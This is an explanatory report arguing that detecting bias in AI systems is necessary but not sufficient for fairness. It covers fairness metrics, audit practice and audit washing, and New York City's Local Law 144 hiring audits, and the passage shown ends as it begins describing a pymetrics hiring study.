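# Why Detecting Bias in an AI System Does Not Make It Fair

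## What bias detection and bias mitigation are

Bias detection means measuring whether an AI system's outputs or errors differ between groups of people. Bias mitigation means changing the system, or the way people use it, to shrink a measured difference. Both belong to the field of algorithmic fairness, which grew as employers, lenders and courts began to hand parts of their decisions to software. The field responds to the worry that a system can be accurate on average and still treat one group badly. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) gives the example of a credit model that maximises a lender's profit while turning down creditworthy minority applicants. The model turns them down because its training data (the past records from which it learned) reflect redlining, the old practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods.

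### Disparity and unfairness

In statistics, bias is a distortion that pushes a result in the same direction every time, unlike random error, which averages out. In *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the US standards institute NIST found this definition too narrow to cover the risks that AI systems pose. For example, suppose a model learns to predict which applicants a company's managers would have hired, and those managers avoided hiring women. The model's predictions could be perfectly accurate and still put women with good applications at a disadvantage.

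This report uses "bias" in a sense closer to that of Friedman and Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), where a biased computer system is one that "systematically and unfairly" discriminates against some people in favour of others. On their account, discrimination is unfair when the system denies someone a good or an opportunity, or gives them a bad outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. Bias is therefore a systematic difference between groups that has no adequate justification. Measurement can show whether a systematic difference exists. A measured difference between groups in outcomes or errors is called a disparity, whatever its cause. Judging whether a disparity is unfair requires facts and values that the measurement doesn't contain.

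US employment law has long separated finding a disparity from judging whether it is justified. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces federal law against discrimination at work, set out the steps for hiring software in *Select Issues* (2023). Its example is an employer who makes every applicant pass a physical agility test. The first question is whether the test screens out women disproportionately. If it does, the second is whether the employer can show that the test is related to the job and necessary to the business. If the employer can show that, the third is whether another test would predict performance about as well and exclude fewer women. Only the first question is about whether a disparity exists, so an agility test might produce identical numbers for firefighters and accountants but be justified for only one of those jobs.

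Measuring disparity can also mislead in two ways. Ferrara points out that a system's results may correlate with gender only because gender correlates with something relevant to the task, such as education level, though whether it is fair to use education level for a given job is a separate question. A system may also favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the effects cancel and the overall rates are equal even though individuals still face different rules depending on their group.

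### How detection works

The simplest method compares outcomes. An analyst divides the number of people in each group who received the favourable result by the size of the group to get its selection rate. Dividing that rate by the highest selection rate of any group gives the impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (2025), a study by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues of the bias audits that New York City requires for automated hiring tools, gives an example. One hundred men and one hundred women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 50/100 = 0.5 for men and 40/100 = 0.4 for women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

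Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb from 1978, an impact ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, the legal term for a selection procedure that disadvantages one group more than others. With 40 women selected, the tool's ratio is exactly 0.8, so it just meets the threshold, but with 39 the ratio would be 0.78 and the tool would fall short.

One woman's application should not carry that much weight, and the text of the four-fifths rule allows for this. A smaller difference may still amount to adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it rests on small numbers (EEOC, 2024). Selection rates of 50% and 40% give an impact ratio of 0.8 however many people apply, but the number of applicants affects how easily chance could produce the gap. If the tool had no underlying preference between men and women, a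 gap of ten points or more would still occur by chance about 16% of the time with 100 applicants of each sex, but less than once in 100,000 times with 1,000 of each. If 10,000 men and 10,000 women apply, and 5,000 men and 4,500 women advance, the ratio is 0.9, well above the rule's 0.8 threshold, even though chance is not a believable explanation for the gap.

Ferrara criticizes fixed cut-offs in general because they raise false alarms in small groups, particularly those formed by combining attributes such as race, sex and age, and miss real differences in large ones. Ferrara proposes replacing the cut-off with a statistical test suited to the group's size, and accepting that some groups have too little data for a conclusion.

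The rule's legal standing is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US executive branch on law, concluded that the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, where the rule appears, adopt an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The Justice Department said that the guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race, since employers could be liable for unequal results regardless of intent. The federal personnel office, OPM, has since removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring regulations. Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* that a proposal to rescind the guidelines had gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but the agency had not yet issued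 a final rule. Employers can keep comparing outcomes across groups whatever happens to the guidelines, because the comparison is a statistical method and not a legal theory, as another article in the National Law Review puts it.

Another method compares errors between groups. For example, a tool that flags benefit claims as possible fraud might be tested on 100 claims from each of two groups, with 20 fraudulent and 80 honest claims in each.

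| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 16 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Honest claims flagged | 4 of 80 | 12 of 80 |
| All claims flagged | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| False positive rate | 5% | 15% |

The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives (here, honest claims) that the system wrongly flags. This tool flags a fifth of each group, so a comparison of outcomes shows no difference between them. Yet an honest claimant in group B is three times as likely to be flagged as one in group A, and fraud in group B more often goes undetected.

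Comparing errors takes more information than comparing outcomes, since the analyst has to know which claims were actually honest. Equal error rates can also conflict with another standard of fairness, that predictions be equally reliable for each group. During the controversy over COMPAS, a US tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, researchers proved that if the thing a system predicts is more common in one group than in another, the system can't meet both standards except in some very restricted cases. Someone therefore has to decide which disparity matters most.

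A tester can also send the system pairs of inputs that match in everything except a name or a group label, such as the same CV under a typically male name and a typically female one. If the scores differ consistently over many CVs, the name must be the cause, because nothing else changed. However, this method detects only bias that depends on what the tester altered. A system that never reads names may still respond to a proxy, meaning a variable such as a postcode that carries information about race or sex. The test would miss this because both CVs in a pair have the same postcode.

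Counterfactual fairness is a more demanding version of the idea behind paired inputs. A prediction meets this standard if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group, including any changes that might have followed, such as a different neighbourhood, school or first job. To check this, an analyst needs a causal model of how group membership shapes the other variables, and people can reasonably disagree about such a model. Ferrara also describes a test that looks for proxies in the system's workings. The tester calculates how much each feature contributed to each decision, then trains a second model to predict a person's group from those contributions alone. If the second model predicts better than chance, the system is treating the groups differently, even where the final rates match.

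### Who carries out an audit

A bias audit is a structured examination of a system for bias. It may use any of these methods, and the choice often depends on what the auditor can access.

A developer's own team has the most access to the system. It can read the training data, inspect the model, pull the stored scores, and retrain the model to see what changes. But it answers to the company whose product it is testing. Independent auditors tend to produce better evaluations than internal teams, according to *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body.

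A hired auditor is a separate organisation that the company pays to audit it, which Groves calls a second-party audit. Meta commissioned one in 2020 on civil rights across its platform, and the auditors found failures on issues from voter suppression to hate speech. Hired auditors see what the client agrees to hand over. Auditors routinely told Groves and colleagues that getting the data was their greatest obstacle.

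Outsiders such as academics, journalists and campaign groups usually have no direct access to the system. They can send it inputs and record the outputs, which suits paired testing well, or they can gather public records. They mostly can't calculate a false positive rate unless they can independently learn how each case turned out. A few public bodies, however, can audit certain algorithms for compliance with the law. Groves names Australia's competition regulator and the Netherlands Court of Audit, and adds that such bodies have used this power sparingly.

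Groves argues that audits should have a wide scope, whoever conducts them. A system that looks fine in a laboratory may produce discriminatory results once staff use it in a particular setting, so auditors should also examine the people and procedures around the software and repeat the audit regularly.

### Where mitigation can act

An organisation that wants to reduce a disparity can intervene at several places:

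- Training data: developers reweight or correct the records before the model learns from them.
- Training objective: developers add a penalty for group differences to the quantity that training minimises.
- Threshold or decision rule: the operator moves the score above which the system reports a match, a risk or a recommendation.
- Output: the operator adjusts the finished results, for instance by reordering a ranked list.
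- Human procedure: the organisation changes what staff do with a result, say by having a second person review each flag before anyone acts on it.
- Withdrawal: the organisation stops using the system, with or without a replacement.

Ferrara describes the different drawbacks of the technical options. Corrected data works with almost any kind of model, but the correction can remove legitimate patterns that were useful for prediction. A penalty in the training objective typically gives the best balance between accuracy and fairness, but developers have to build it for a particular type of model and be able to train that model. Adjusting thresholds or outputs needs no retraining, so it suits an old system or one bought from a vendor who won't give access to the model, but artificially changing the results often makes the model perform worse.

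Replacing a system may be less drastic than it sounds. The EEOC noted in its 2023 guidance that developing an algorithm can produce several alternatives that work about equally well, and that an employer who finds an adverse impact during development can choose one with a smaller impact. The agency warned that an employer might be liable for failing to adopt a less discriminatory version it had considered.

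### From one measurement to the next

Detecting and mitigating bias involves five steps: measuring the outcomes, finding the cause of any gap, deciding whether to act, changing the system, and measuring again. For the hiring tool that advanced 50 men and 40 women, an auditor calculates the selection rates and reports the gap. An analyst looks for the cause and might find that the tool deducts points for breaks in employment, which more of the women have. Someone with authority over the tool then has to decide whether such breaks are relevant to the job and whether the company will change the deduction. If they decide to drop it, developers remove it and retrain the model. The auditor then calculates the selection rates again on a new set of applicants.

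## The argument that detection is necessary but not sufficient

Suppose the company with the hiring tool stops after the first of the five steps. Its auditor has reported the gap between men and women, and the tool carries on deducting points for breaks in employment. The next hundred women who apply can expect to do no better than the last hundred. The argument that detection is necessary for fairness but not sufficient for it generalises from cases like this one:

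1. Whether a system is fair depends on how it treats people.
2. Measuring a disparity leaves that treatment as it was unless someone acts on the result.
3. Nobody can aim such action at a disparity, or check that it worked, without measuring.

Premises 1 and 2 imply that detection isn't enough. Premise 3 implies that anyone who sets out to reduce a disparity needs it anyway.

Groves calls algorithm audits "necessary, but not sufficient" for accountability, which she takes to mean that developers answer for failures, withdraw faulty products and compensate people they have harmed. Her reason is premise 2, that developers don't necessarily act on what an audit finds. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* reaches the same conclusion about hiring software. In *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2019) warn against confusing diagnosis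 with treatment. They point out that people know the extent of mass incarceration and homelessness but still lack the will or the consensus to deal with them.

### Whether publicity is enough

One reply is that publishing evidence of bias can shame a developer into fixing it. If that happened reliably, publication would be sufficient in practice, even though detecting bias doesn't logically guarantee a fix.

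The best evidence for this reply comes from professional basketball. A study by Price and Wolfers found that NBA referees called about 4% more fouls on players when the referees were of another race. *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* (Pope, Price and Wolfers, 2014) compares the gap before and after referees learned of this finding. The gap was 0.18 fouls per 48 minutes in the 1991 to 2002 seasons and 0.23 in the 2003 to 2006 seasons. In May 2007 the first study reached the front page of the New York Times, and star players discussed it in public. Over the next four seasons the gap was almost exactly zero.

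The league's administrators told the researchers they had not discussed the study with referees or changed the referees' training or incentives. The referees who left had been no more biased than those who stayed, and the share of mixed-race crews fell slightly after 2007. Pope and colleagues concluded that the referees had most likely corrected themselves. The later journal version of *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* is more cautious and acknowledges that pressure from the league or adjustments by players might explain the result. The size of the change is also uncertain, since a shift that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

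Premise 2 still holds even if publicity caused the whole change. The study measured the referees' decisions, and the referees could change those decisions themselves. But a model's scores stay the same, however much press coverage the findings get, until someone retrains it, moves a threshold or stops using it.

Publicity sometimes prompts the people who control a system to improve it. Microsoft and IBM, for instance, reported improvements to their face analysis products after a 2018 audit named them. But Inioluwa Deborah Raji, an auditor who has studied that episode, told The Markup (*Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?*, 2021) that public outcry is unreliable. People can understand from a photograph what it means for software to get a face wrong, but bias in an interest-rate algorithm is much harder to get angry about.

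Meta's civil rights audit shows that a company can still choose how to respond even when a finding is well publicised. Sheryl Sandberg, then Meta's chief operating officer, responded to the auditors' report by saying the company would adopt more of their proposals, but not all. In the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, Goodman and Tréhu (2022) conclude from this case that reputational damage isn't enough to force reform.

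In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) collected 341 academic audit studies published between 2018 and 2022, along with audits by journalists, campaign groups, regulators, law firms and consultants. They found that only some of the audits led to the results their authors wanted. Among academic studies of particular products or models, about a third of the abstracts mentioned bias and only 14% mentioned accountability. Journalists had the most effect, and their investigations helped end the use of a liver transplant algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients. Campaign groups often succeeded through the courts. The American Civil Liberties Union, for example, won an injunction against an algorithm's cuts to support for people with developmental disabilities in Idaho.

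The successes of journalism depended on a judge, an agency or a company making the change. The evidence doesn't show how often journalism works, because Birhane and colleagues picked two of the most prominent outlets to study.

### Whether a system can become fairer without an audit

Premise 3 is easier to attack. Without calculating an impact ratio, an organisation can end a system's unfair treatment of people by switching the system off, or prevent it by never building the system.

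In the UK, the non-profit legal organisation Foxglove helped to overturn an algorithm that set A-level grades and to halt one that the Home Office used to sort visa applications. According to Birhane and colleagues, Foxglove works mainly through legal analysis, interviews and existing research, so it doesn't always need its own statistical audit.

In *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could make such decisions before a police force buys anything. They asked 30 police officers, community representatives and academics to judge 13 possible uses of AI, with an explicit focus on racial bias. The participants were open to most of the uses and rejected three outright. All four groups that filled in a worksheet on predicting which individuals pose a risk marked that use as unacceptable.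 They objected to the premise of predicting reoffending, so a better score on a bias test would not have answered their objection.

Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, explain why such objections can come before measurement. A system can have equal error rates and still serve a punitive welfare policy, or carry out surveillance that nobody should have automated. They want auditors to ask who chose the system's objective, who controls it, who is harmed by its errors and who can contest its decisions. They still consider ordinary audits necessary.

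So "necessary" is too strong if it means that no system ever becomes fairer without an audit. But the exceptions are limited. The workshop's participants had information sheets describing the known risks of each use, and much of what researchers know about bias in police software comes from people who measured it elsewhere. Switching a system off also doesn't make its replacement fair. If officials go back to sorting visa applications by hand, they may favour the same nationalities that the algorithm did, and someone would have to compare the outcomes to find out. An organisation that keeps its system might narrow a gap by luck, but it couldn't know this without measuring the gap. Premise 3 therefore holds for anyone who wants to correct a system and have evidence that the correction worked.

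### How an audit can do harm

Some critics think an audit that nobody acts on can be worse than no audit. Goodman and Tréhu describe the risk of audit washing, which means citing an audit as assurance that its content does not support. A company that has passed a weak audit can answer complaints by pointing to it, and customers or regulators may then stop looking, in which case the audit has made mitigation less likely.

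The evidence is a set of cases, one of which concerns the privacy assessments that the US Federal Trade Commission requires of companies under some settlements. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although Google had lost several court rulings during the period covered, including some that suggested it had broken federal wiretapping law. These assessments measure a company against its own goals, so they are easier to pass than an audit against an outside standard.

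Another case is HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates. In January 2021 it announced that an audit by ORCAA, mathematician Cathy O'Neil's firm, had found that its predictions "work as advertised" on fairness and bias. The Markup reported that the audit covered one hiring test for people early in their careers and didn't examine the code or the training data. Birhane and colleagues write that HireVue defined the audit's scope, but HireVue's chief data scientist said that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use and that the company hadn't limited its access. HireVue also said that its press release made the scope clear.

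HireVue changed its product around this time, as Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) reported. Birhane and colleagues attribute its announcement of changes to a privacy group's formal complaint to the Federal Trade Commission. The episode shows how easily a company can advertise a narrow result as a broad one, though it doesn't prove that the remaining tests discriminated against anyone.

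The strongest evidence that audits can give false assurance comes from outside AI. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. At 240 plants, managers kept choosing and paying their own pollution auditors. The other 233 were randomly assigned auditors paid from a common pool, and engineers rechecked a fifth of the readings. The auditors paid by the plants reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on particulate matter, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors in the second group were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit.

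The plants with honest auditors also cut their pollution, by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. The cuts came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator could close or disconnect from water and electricity. Duflo and colleagues had improved the information reaching a regulator that already had the power to punish, so the result doesn't show that measurement is sufficient on its own.

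A fairness audit may be harder to verify than a pollution reading, because an engineer can repeat the reading, while two honest auditors can disagree about which disparity to measure. Auditors can also give false assurance without lying. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, examined five audits of software that US crime laboratories use to interpret mixed DNA samples. All five could count as compliant with the published standard, but its developers had hoped that each laboratory would restrict its use of the software where tests revealed failures. None of the audit reports set such restrictions, and they avoided describing errors as failures. At least one court has nonetheless counted compliance with the standard in favour of admitting the software's results. The study isn't about differences between groups, but a vague fairness standard could fail in the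 same way.

The sociologist Mona Sloane goes further, writing in *The Algorithmic Auditing Trap* that audits can become "toothless reputation polishers" and can legitimise tools that shouldn't exist because they rest on pseudoscience. For example, an auditor might confirm that a tool for inferring honesty from facial movements scores men and women equally, even if its scores are no more accurate than chance for either. Her essay is an opinion piece, and it relies mainly on the point that "algorithmic audit" has no clear definition, so a company can use the rigorous-sounding term for almost any check.

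*Fairness Audits as Theater*, a 2026 post on the blog of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, argues that audits are theatre because of three structural problems. First, an auditor paid by the company has a reason to pick fairness metrics that the system will pass. Second, an audit tests the algorithm apart from its setting, which the post calls "context collapse". For example, a hiring tool might treat men and women with the same degree alike and still reproduce any inequality in who got the degree. Third, a finished audit gives the company legitimacy that it can use in court and with its critics, although nothing obliges it to fix what the auditor found.

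The post's reasoning is better than its evidence. It offers no new data and retells well-known cases, not always reliably. It says a health-care algorithm predicted mortality to identify patients for palliative care, whereas Ragnedda and Ruiu describe a system that predicted costs to choose patients for additional care. The post also uses the COMPAS dispute to illustrate the choice of metric, and each side did cite the measure that suited it. But the journalists who found the racial gap in COMPAS weren't working for its developer, so the case doesn't show that a paying client corrupts the choice of metric.

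In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) agree that current approaches can be harmful, and they propose credible standards as the remedy. Showing that audits leave people worse off overall would require comparing audited companies with similar unaudited ones, and the critics mostly offer individual cases. Those cases show that an audit is weak evidence of fairness until one knows who chose the measures and what the auditor saw, but they aren't a reason to stop measuring. Even the ICLR post suggests that nobody should deploy a system without a written justification if one group's false positive rate is more than 20% above the others'.

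### What measurement achieves on its own

Abebe and colleagues argue that diagnosing a problem is worthwhile even without a solution. One of their examples is Latanya Sweeney's study of online advertising, which found that searches for first names common among African Americans were more likely to bring up advertisements suggesting an arrest record. A person searching for one name could not have seen the pattern. Such studies are most useful when a company keeps its system secret. Abebe and colleagues also think the studies are less likely to become a substitute for deeper reform, because they don't claim to solve the problem.

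They also warn against treating a diagnostic measure as the goal. Some employers enforce the four-fifths rule strictly and overlook other kinds of discrimination. A company can get its impact ratio above 0.8 and still have a workplace that drives women out.

People outside the company can also use measurements as evidence. O'Neil's auditing firm and her non-profit now supply statistical evidence for lawsuits against large technology companies, according to SuperDataScience's *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On, with Dr. Cathy O'Neil* (2026). Vague validation studies can mislead judges, but in two of the DNA cases that Jin and colleagues describe, federal courts excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratories' own studies had validated.

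Companies seem to understand that finding bias doesn't fix it. O'Neil told The Markup that she most often loses auditing jobs because lawyers fear finding a problem they can't fix, after which the company could no longer plausibly deny knowing about it. The finding would limit what the company could say in court without changing how the system treats anyone.

However, people can use the same evidence of bias for opposing purposes. Jorgensen and colleagues cite interviews by Ziosi and Pruss about a crime prediction algorithm in Chicago. Community groups used the evidence of bias to argue for liberation and healing, while public officials used it to reaffirm existing power structures.

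A measurement is also more credible when whoever made it has no stake in the remedy. If an auditor designs the correction and tests the corrected system, a bad result would count against the auditor's own work. An auditor who sells corrections also has a reason to find problems that need them. Groves therefore recommends separating the people who prepare a company for an audit, those who carry it out and those who certify it, so that companies aren't "marking their own homework". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns safety and security at leading AI companies, recommends limits on the other services that auditors sell, waiting periods before staff move between auditor and client, and a ban on lead auditors holding shares in the company they audit.

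These proposals borrow from finance. The Gujarat experiment partly supports them. It changed who chose and paid the auditors, but it didn't test whether auditors should also give advice. Separation also has a drawback, because the auditor may understand the failure better than anyone at the company. An auditor can still report which people the system fails and under what conditions, leave the choice of fix to the developer, and come back to measure the result.

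## Hiring audits in New York City and what they leave out

New York City requires employers to check some hiring software for bias, but it doesn't require them to correct what they find. Under a law enforced since July 2023, an outside auditor measures a tool's results every year and the employer publishes them. The law gives a rare view of what happens when a government requires only measurement.

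### What Local Law 144 requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) covers software that uses statistics or machine learning to give candidates a score, a label or a recommendation. Under the city's rules, such a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way. Suppose a bank ranks applicants by a software score worth 40%, an interview worth 30% and a written test worth 30%. The law applies because the score has more weight than either of the others. If the bank makes the score and the interview worth 35% each, the law no longer applies to the same software.

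The law also protects only employees being considered for promotion and people who have applied for a specific job, so an employer doesn't need an audit to use software that searches a bank of CVs for people to approach.

An employer whose tool counts has four duties:

1. It must have an independent auditor examine the tool no more than a year before using it. The auditor can't have helped to build, sell or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either.
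2. The auditor must calculate the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two.
3. The employer must publish those figures on its website, along with the number of applicants in each group and the number whose sex or race is unknown.
4. The employer must tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Candidates can ask for another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

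Some tools only score applicants and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median. Gerchick and colleagues object that employers use many different cut-offs. For example, if 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the published impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, the selection rates are 16% for men and 4% for women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.25.

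The law sets no minimum impact ratio. In its official answers to employers' questions, New York City states that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results" of an audit. The rules include an example audit of an imaginary tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". The tool's impact ratio is 0.58 for white applicants and 0.33 for Asian women. An employer who published those figures would have met its duties and could keep using the tool. The example includes only 12 Asian women, so their ratio would be weak evidence, but the employer wouldn't have to investigate further.

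An employer complies with Local Law 144 once it has published the ratio and notified the candidates, even if the ratio is poor. A tool with a poor ratio may still break other laws against discrimination, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces Local Law 144, passes discrimination complaints to the city's human rights commission.

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes how New York City's audit law was supposed to make hiring fairer. Job seekers would avoid employers with bad results and regulators might investigate them, so employers would look for fairer tools. This depends on employers publishing results that people can find and understand.

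### What employers published

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, for up to half an hour each. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Most of the employers hire Cornell graduates, so the result may not hold for shops or warehouses.

Nobody outside the companies can know whether the 95% of these employers that published no audit broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool doesn't count, or may be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the absence of an audit can't be read as a violation. Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up emails, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. Another employer published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

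Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that employers published were below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. Wright and colleagues doubt that this is because the tools were mostly fair, since auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several auditors also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

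Employers have a reason to withhold poor audit results. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts separately, so a year of violations would cost no more than about $547,500. Publishing a ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a discrimination case that would cost the employer much more. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down a report with low ratios for two groups, though it may simply have stopped using the tool in New York. This doesn't prove that employers hid their worst results, but it does make the published results a poor guide to the unpublished ones.

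Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that the law had led some employers to avoid AI hiring tools even without enforcement. No law requires employers to publish the selection rates of human recruiters, so applicants can't tell whether people treat them any better than software would.

Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, which gave them 116 audits from 44 reports. Of these audits, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Much of the difference between that figure and the earlier nine ratios in 386 (2.3%) comes from counting audits instead of ratios. The city's sample audits each contain 23 ratios. If 2.3% of ratios were low and fell at random, about four in ten audits of that size would contain at least one. All the low ratios came from comparing racial groups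 or combinations of race and sex, and none from comparing men with women overall.

In practice, the yearly audits mostly can't show whether employers improved their tools after a poor result. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-up reports for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some follow-ups used data from the same period as the first audit, and some employers replaced the old report with the new one. The reports also usually didn't identify which version of a tool the auditor had tested. If a ratio rose from 0.75 to 0.85, the employer might have fixed the tool, but might also have had different applicants or chosen different data.

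### Applicants missing from the figures

An auditor can calculate a group's selection rate only from applicants whose group is known. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The city bars auditors from inferring the missing information.

Gerchick and colleagues tested how much applicants of unknown group could change the impact ratio. Suppose a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and the group of another *x* applicants is unknown. If all the unknown applicants belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie between *s*/(*n* + *x*), if the tool rejected all of them, and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*), if it selected all of them. Dividing both limits by the reported rate of the most-selected group gives a range for the impact ratio.

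For example, say a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, and another 20 applicants didn't state their sex. The published ratio for women is 0.9. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 45/120, or 37.5%, and the ratio would be 0.75. If the tool selected all 20 women, the ratio would be 1.08. So a tool can pass comfortably on the published ratio even though it might fail if the missing applicants were counted.

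Across the published audits, 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8 in this way. That figure takes the worst case for each group separately, though the unknown applicants can't all belong to every group at once. Gerchick and colleagues also tried the milder assumption that the unknown applicants were spread across groups in the same proportions as the known ones. In the example, ten of the 20 unknown applicants would then be women, and the lowest possible ratio would be 0.82, which still passes. Under this assumption, 28% of the ratios could fall below 0.8. Both percentages count ratios that could be below 0.8, so they don't estimate how many tools are biased. Auditors could narrow the range by reporting how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected, which the law doesn't require.

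An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Wright and colleagues found that auditors had omitted a fifth of all ratios for this reason in the reports they studied, mostly those of Indigenous groups. The exclusion is statistically sensible, but it means the audit doesn't check how the tool treats those applicants.

Other audits used no data from real applicants. When an employer has too little data, the auditor can use "test data", and the city sets no standard for it. Gerchick and colleagues found test data in 16% of the reports. One auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, and another used test data in which every group had the same selection rate. Such data can't show how a tool treats people. One audit based purely on test data still came with a dashboard that marked every result green. Another auditor said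 tools had "passed" even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

### The state's review of the city's enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The city department responsible for enforcement had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods,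 and whether companies had posted their results properly. Both write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so gains from stricter enforcement.

The department relied mainly on complaints and received few. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling the city's 311 hotline to report problems with hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer. The low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence of how many employers comply.

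In its reply, the department said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to route complaints properly and to consult the city's technology office. It declined to search for violations beyond those in complaints. It also declined to investigate all 17 potential violations, though it said it might look at some.

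Enforcement may now become stricter for other reasons. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, told clients to expect more aggressive action from the department under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has more money and staff. This could lead to more and better audits. But the possible violations that the Comptroller's staff counted were all failures to audit or publish properly. A company that corrected them all could keep using a tool with an impact ratio of 0.5 unless another law prohibited it.

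### How pooling hides a gap

An audit can follow the rules, include every applicant and still miss a disparity, because the city lets auditors pool data. A vendor can combine the records of several employers that use its tool, even if they used it to fill different kinds of jobs. The following figures, for a tool that screens applicants for two jobs, show how pooling can hide a disparity.

| | Majority applicants selected | Minority applicants selected | Minority rate divided by majority rate |
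|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 80 of 100 (80%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Job B | 60 of 300 (20%) | 15 of 100 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Both jobs | 140 of 400 (35%) | 195 of 400 (48.75%) | 1.39 |

For each job, the minority group's selection rate is three-quarters of the majority's, which is below four-fifths. When the auditor combines the jobs, the minority group appears to be well ahead, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. This happens because most minority applicants applied for Job A, which accepts a large share of its applicants, while most majority applicants applied for Job B, which accepts few. The pooled rates therefore reflect which job people applied for as well as how the tool treats them. An auditor who saw only the bottom row would report an impact ratio of 0.72 for the majority group, and an employer trying to correct that would widen the real gap.

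Auditors have a good reason to pool data across jobs, since many jobs have too few applicants for a reliable comparison. Even the gap in Job B, with 400 applicants, would arise by chance about a quarter of the time if the tool treated both groups alike. But an auditor can also combine the evidence by calculating the shortfall in each job and adding the results. If the tool had selected minority applicants at the majority's rate, it would have selected 60 more of them for Job A and five more for Job B, a total shortfall of 65 people. Because this method compares applicants only with others who wanted the same job, the uneven mix of applicants across jobs can't hide the gap.

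### The pymetrics study

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) made this comparison with real applicants, using records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants with online games. The data run from December 2018 to December 2022 and cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The data-sharing agreement gave the company no power to edit or veto the research.

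Applicants play games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and trust. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in pymetrics' database. The model scores each new applicant between 0 and 1. Like the company, the researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. On average, the models recommended about 58% of applicants. Employers usually reject the rest without human review.

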